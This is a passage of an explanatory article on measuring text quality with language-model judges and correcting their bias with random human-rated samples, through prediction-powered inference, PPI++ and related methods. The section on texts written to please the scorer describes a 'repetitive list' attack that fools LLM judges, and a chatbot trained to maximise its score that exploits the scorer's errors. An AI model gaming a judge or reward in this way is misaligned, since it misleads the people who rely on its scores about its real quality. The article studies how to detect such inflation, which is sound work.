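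Real candidates probably fall between the last two rows of the table. They answer the same question and usually come from the same model, so they are likely to be good or bad together, but they also differ. Hashemi and colleagues did not test their scores on choosing among similar candidates. To find out how good the chosen responses are, an evaluator can have people rate a random sample of them.

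### When the texts change

The population changes when the new texts, or the people who rate them, differ from those used to fit the system. Two kinds are relatively easy to describe. In a covariate shift, the mix of texts changes, but people would rate any particular text as before. In a label shift, the shares of good and bad texts change, but the texts within each group look like the earlier ones. Real changes often fit neither description.

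The human ratings in *LLM-RUBRIC* show that a seemingly small change can matter a lot. The same three assistants took part in both the synthetic training conversations and the real ones. One had no documents, one had the web pages people most often clicked when searching for the topic, and one had pages from a keyword search.

| Assistant | Mean satisfaction, synthetic | Mean satisfaction, real | Change |
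|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 2.3 | 2.67 | +0.37 |
| Most-clicked pages | 3.1 | 2.92 | −0.18 |
| Keyword search | 3.0 | 2.70 | −0.30 |

Suppose a system had learned each assistant's synthetic average and predicted it for every real conversation. Over all 223 conversations, its expected scores would average 2.79, while the human ratings averaged 2.76, so its bias would be 0.03 or 0.04 points. Yet it would underrate the assistant without documents by 0.37 points and overrate the one with keyword search by 0.30. It would predict a gap of 0.7 points between those two assistants, when the real gap was 0.03.

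If the ratings are treated as independent, the changes for these two assistants are each about three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The change for the assistant with the most-clicked pages could be. The cause is unclear because several things changed at once. The real users judged their own conversations, whereas the earlier judges read conversations written by a model, and only 13 of the 24 judges took part in the second round.

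The calibration network could plausibly have made this mistake. It can identify the assistant without documents from the zeros that stand in for the citation questions. If it learned from the synthetic data that people are less satisfied with such conversations, its scores for the real ones would be too low. Hashemi and colleagues don't report the signed error for each assistant, which would show whether this happened.

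Changing the language model that supplies the scores can have the same effect as changing the texts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that scores for the same responses can change when the judge is replaced. The paper compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive releases of MiniMax's models on four datasets. Moving to the next larger or newer judge gave a robust improvement only in the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. An evaluator who upgrades the model therefore can't assume that the new scores are better, or that a correction fitted to the old model still applies.

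### Texts written to please the scorer

Texts also change because people write, or train models, to get a high score. Hashemi and colleagues give the examples of students writing for an automatic grader and conspirators writing emails to fool a system that searches for evidence. They also suggest using the predicted score as a reward for training a chatbot. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. The effect resembles the winner's curse, but training can produce kinds of text that weren't among the original candidates.

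Length is an obvious target. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that language-model judges favoured longer answers even when they were no clearer or more accurate. The judges recognised two identical answers as a tie, but a "repetitive list" attack, which adds a reworded copy of an answer's own list, could fool them. According to Yang and colleagues, stronger judges still have this bias, but less of it.

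Correcting for length without human ratings can make results worse, because people sometimes prefer longer texts for good reasons. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction on real news summaries, where length correlated with human scores at 0.79. The correction reduced recovery of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. On a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, it reduced recovery of the top two from 0.58 to 0.52. It helped only where the reference judgements didn't favour longer texts as the judge did. Checking this requires human ratings of the texts in question.

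### Correcting the average with a rated sample

An evaluator can get an unbiased average from a system with any amount of bias by having people rate a random sample of the new texts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method. For an average rating, the estimate is

mean expected score of all texts + mean of (human rating − expected score) in the rated sample.

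Suppose 10,000 conversations have a mean expected score of 3.10. People rate 200 of them, chosen at random, and their ratings average 0.15 points below the expected scores for those conversations. The corrected estimate is 3.10 − 0.15 = 2.95.

Let m be the expected score and Y the human rating of a randomly drawn text. The average of the estimate over repeated samples is

E[m] + E[Y − m] = E[m] + E[Y] − E[m] = E[Y].

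The expected scores cancel, so the estimate is unbiased however wrong they are. The proof doesn't use any of the five kinds of calibration. Random numbers in place of expected scores would also give an unbiased estimate, but a noisier one.

The quality of the scores affects only the precision. If the gaps between human ratings and expected scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the expected scores themselves have one of 0.5, the standard error is

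√(0.6²/200 + 0.5²/10,000) = 0.043.

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 2.87 to 3.03. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human ratings, so scoring more texts automatically would hardly help. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.82, an average of 200 ratings without the automatic scores would have a standard error of 0.058. Reducing that to 0.043 would take about 370 ratings, so the automatic scores save about 170 human ratings in this example.

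Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and tested it on scientific data. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, for instance, they needed 189 human-labelled images with the method and 449 without it.

Poor scores can make the estimate less precise than human ratings alone. On the real conversations in *LLM-RUBRIC*, the human satisfaction ratings had a standard deviation of 0.79. The published RMSE and correlation of GPT-3.5's raw expected score imply that its errors had a standard deviation between 0.78 and 0.90, so these scores would have saved almost nothing and might have done harm. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the scores a weight, λ:

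mean human rating in the sample + λ × (mean score of all texts − mean score in the sample).

With λ = 1 this is the original estimate, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human ratings. Suppose the 200 rated conversations have a mean human rating of 2.90 and a mean expected score of 3.05. The estimate is 2.95 for λ = 1, 2.925 for λ = 0.5 and 2.90 for λ = 0. Any λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, because the two mean expected scores are equal on average. The method chooses the λ that minimises the variance, which makes it "essentially never worse" than using human ratings alone.

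With the best weight and many unrated texts, the share of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between the model's scores and human ratings. That is 16% for a correlation of 0.4, as in *LLM-RUBRIC*, and 49% for a correlation of 0.7.

### Tail probabilities and comparisons

The same method corrects the share of low ratings. The evaluator uses the tail probability F(2) in place of the expected score, and codes each human rating as 1 if it is 2 or lower and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tail probabilities average 0.20 over all 10,000 conversations and 0.21 in the rated sample, but people give 27% of the sampled conversations a 1 or a 2. The corrected share is 0.20 + (0.27 − 0.21) = 0.26. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.32.

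Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate medians and other quantiles by counting how many predictions fall at or below a threshold. Their formula uses a single predicted value for each case. With a predicted distribution, the evaluator can instead use the predicted probability of a rating at or below the threshold. This probability will usually be closer to the outcome on average than a yes-or-no count based on the expected score, though both versions are unbiased.

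Rare ratings remain hard to measure if the system can't predict which texts receive them. Correcting each tail probability separately can also produce estimates that contradict each other, as isotonic regression can, or a negative share. The evaluator then has to make the estimates consistent, which may introduce a small bias.

To compare two chatbots, the evaluator rates a random sample from each and corrects each average separately. With 200 ratings per chatbot and the standard error above, the difference has a 95% interval of about ±0.12 points, easily narrow enough to reveal the error of 0.4 in the comparison of A and B. A single pooled correction wouldn't help, because the pooled bias is zero.

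### What the rated sample has to be

The proof assumes that the rated texts are a random sample of the texts the evaluator wants to know about. A convenient sample can easily break this assumption. For example, Hashemi and colleagues suggest treating users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as another kind of human rating, but users who click may be unusually pleased or annoyed, so their average gap could differ from everyone else's. The worst-scoring conversations aren't a random sample either. As with the winner's curse, they tend to include texts that the system has underrated, so applying their average gap to all texts would push the estimate too high.

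The evaluator can sample some conversations more often than others if they know the sampling rates. Suppose people rate one in ten of the conversations with a high tail probability and one in a hundred of the rest. The evaluator multiplies each gap in the first group by 10 and each gap in the second by 100, adds up the results and divides by the total number of conversations. This keeps the estimate unbiased while directing more human attention to likely failures.

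The judges also have to represent the people whose opinion counts. With only a few judges, the true uncertainty is larger than the simple formula gives, as in a direct test for bias.

The scoring system must not have learned from the same 200 ratings. Otherwise, the balance property could bring the measured gap close to zero even if the scores were biased on other texts. The individual gaps would also vary too little, making the confidence interval too narrow.

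If all the available ratings are needed for training, cross-fitting can use them for both training and correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) trains several models, as in cross-validation, and measures the gap between each model's predictions and the ratings it wasn't trained on. Each unrated text gets the average of the models' predictions. Zrnic and Candès found this consistently more powerful than setting aside some of the ratings for training, with confidence intervals that varied less between runs.

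Old ratings work for new texts only under extra assumptions. Under a covariate shift, the evaluator can reweight them if the change in the mix is known. Under a label shift, the evaluator can use the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge flags 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 20% of good ones, and it flags 34% of this month's conversations. The share of bad ones is then

(0.34 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20.

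Angelopoulos and colleagues used a version of this calculation, with human labels from 2013, to count plankton in images from 2014. The calculation is valid only if the error rates stay the same, and texts written to get high scores are designed to change those rates.

Suppose the company in the earlier example trains its chatbot to maximise the expected score, and the mean score rises from 3.10 to 3.40. Reusing the old gap of −0.15 would suggest that satisfaction has risen from 2.95 to 3.25. If people rate 200 of the new conversations and the gap is now −0.40, the corrected estimate is 3.00, so most of the apparent gain came from exploiting the scorer's errors. Samples of this size can't reliably detect small changes in the gap, since the difference between two gaps measured on 200 ratings each has a margin of error of about 0.12 points.

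### Tests with language-model judges

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' responses. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair of chatbots had between 414 and 494 votes. The researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as known and the rest as hidden, and repeated this 1,000 times. A 90% confidence interval should contain the true win rate in about 90% of the repetitions.

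| Method | How often the interval contained the true win rate | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts without correction | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the judge and the pair | – |
| Prediction-powered inference | Slightly more than 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 0.27–0.30 |
| Correction by error rates | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |

The uncorrected intervals failed completely for GPT-4o mini on one pair and for both judges on another, so using the newer judge did not guarantee an unbiased average. The error-rate correction calculated above was valid but almost useless. For the pair with Qwen3-235B, both judges were so close to chance that the divisor was only 0.14, which magnifies every sampling error about sevenfold.

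The test supports the claim that the correction removes bias, but it doesn't show that the judges saved any human effort. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 known votes alone would give a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, narrower than the intervals from PPI++. Better judges would help, and so would larger samples, because the theory behind PPI++ assumes enough ratings to choose the weight well.

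Each of these verdicts was either a win or a loss. For ratings on a scale, Chen and colleagues show that the most precise estimate comes from replacing each score with the average human rating of texts with that score, then applying the correction. Recalibrating the scores, for example with isotonic regression, could therefore narrow the interval, and the random sample would still protect against bias.

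A predicted distribution can help further if its shape contains information that its mean lacks. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) uses the rated sample to learn how human ratings depend on the whole distribution. For instance, two texts may both have an expected score of 3, one with all its probability on 3 and the other with half on 2 and half on 4. If people tend to rate texts like the second lower, the method can learn this. The distributions needn't be calibrated, and with large samples the method is at least as precise as human ratings alone.

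They tested it with GPT-5.4 nano on 10,000 wine reviews rated from 80 to 99 and 4,386 written requests rated for politeness from 1 to 25. The intervals were shorter than those from methods that used only the mean or the most likely rating, and they contained the true value about as often as they should. But the tests estimated regression coefficients, such as how much a wine's rating rises with its price. For a simple average, the gain depends on whether the shape of the distribution predicts the errors of its mean, which these tests don't measure.

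### What the correction can't do for single texts

Subtracting 0.15 from all 10,000 expected scores would remove the bias from their average, but it would leave their order unchanged, and a single score would still typically be off by 0.6 points. An evaluator deciding whether one conversation was bad learns almost nothing from the corrected average and still needs a well-calibrated tail probability or a human reader.

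The winner's curse also returns if the evaluator corrects the averages of many systems and picks the highest. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a chatbot, each with an independent standard error of 0.043. The highest of the ten corrected averages will be about 0.07 points too high on average, although each estimate is unbiased. After choosing the winner, the company can get an unbiased estimate of its quality by drawing a new random sample of ratings from that version's conversations alone.
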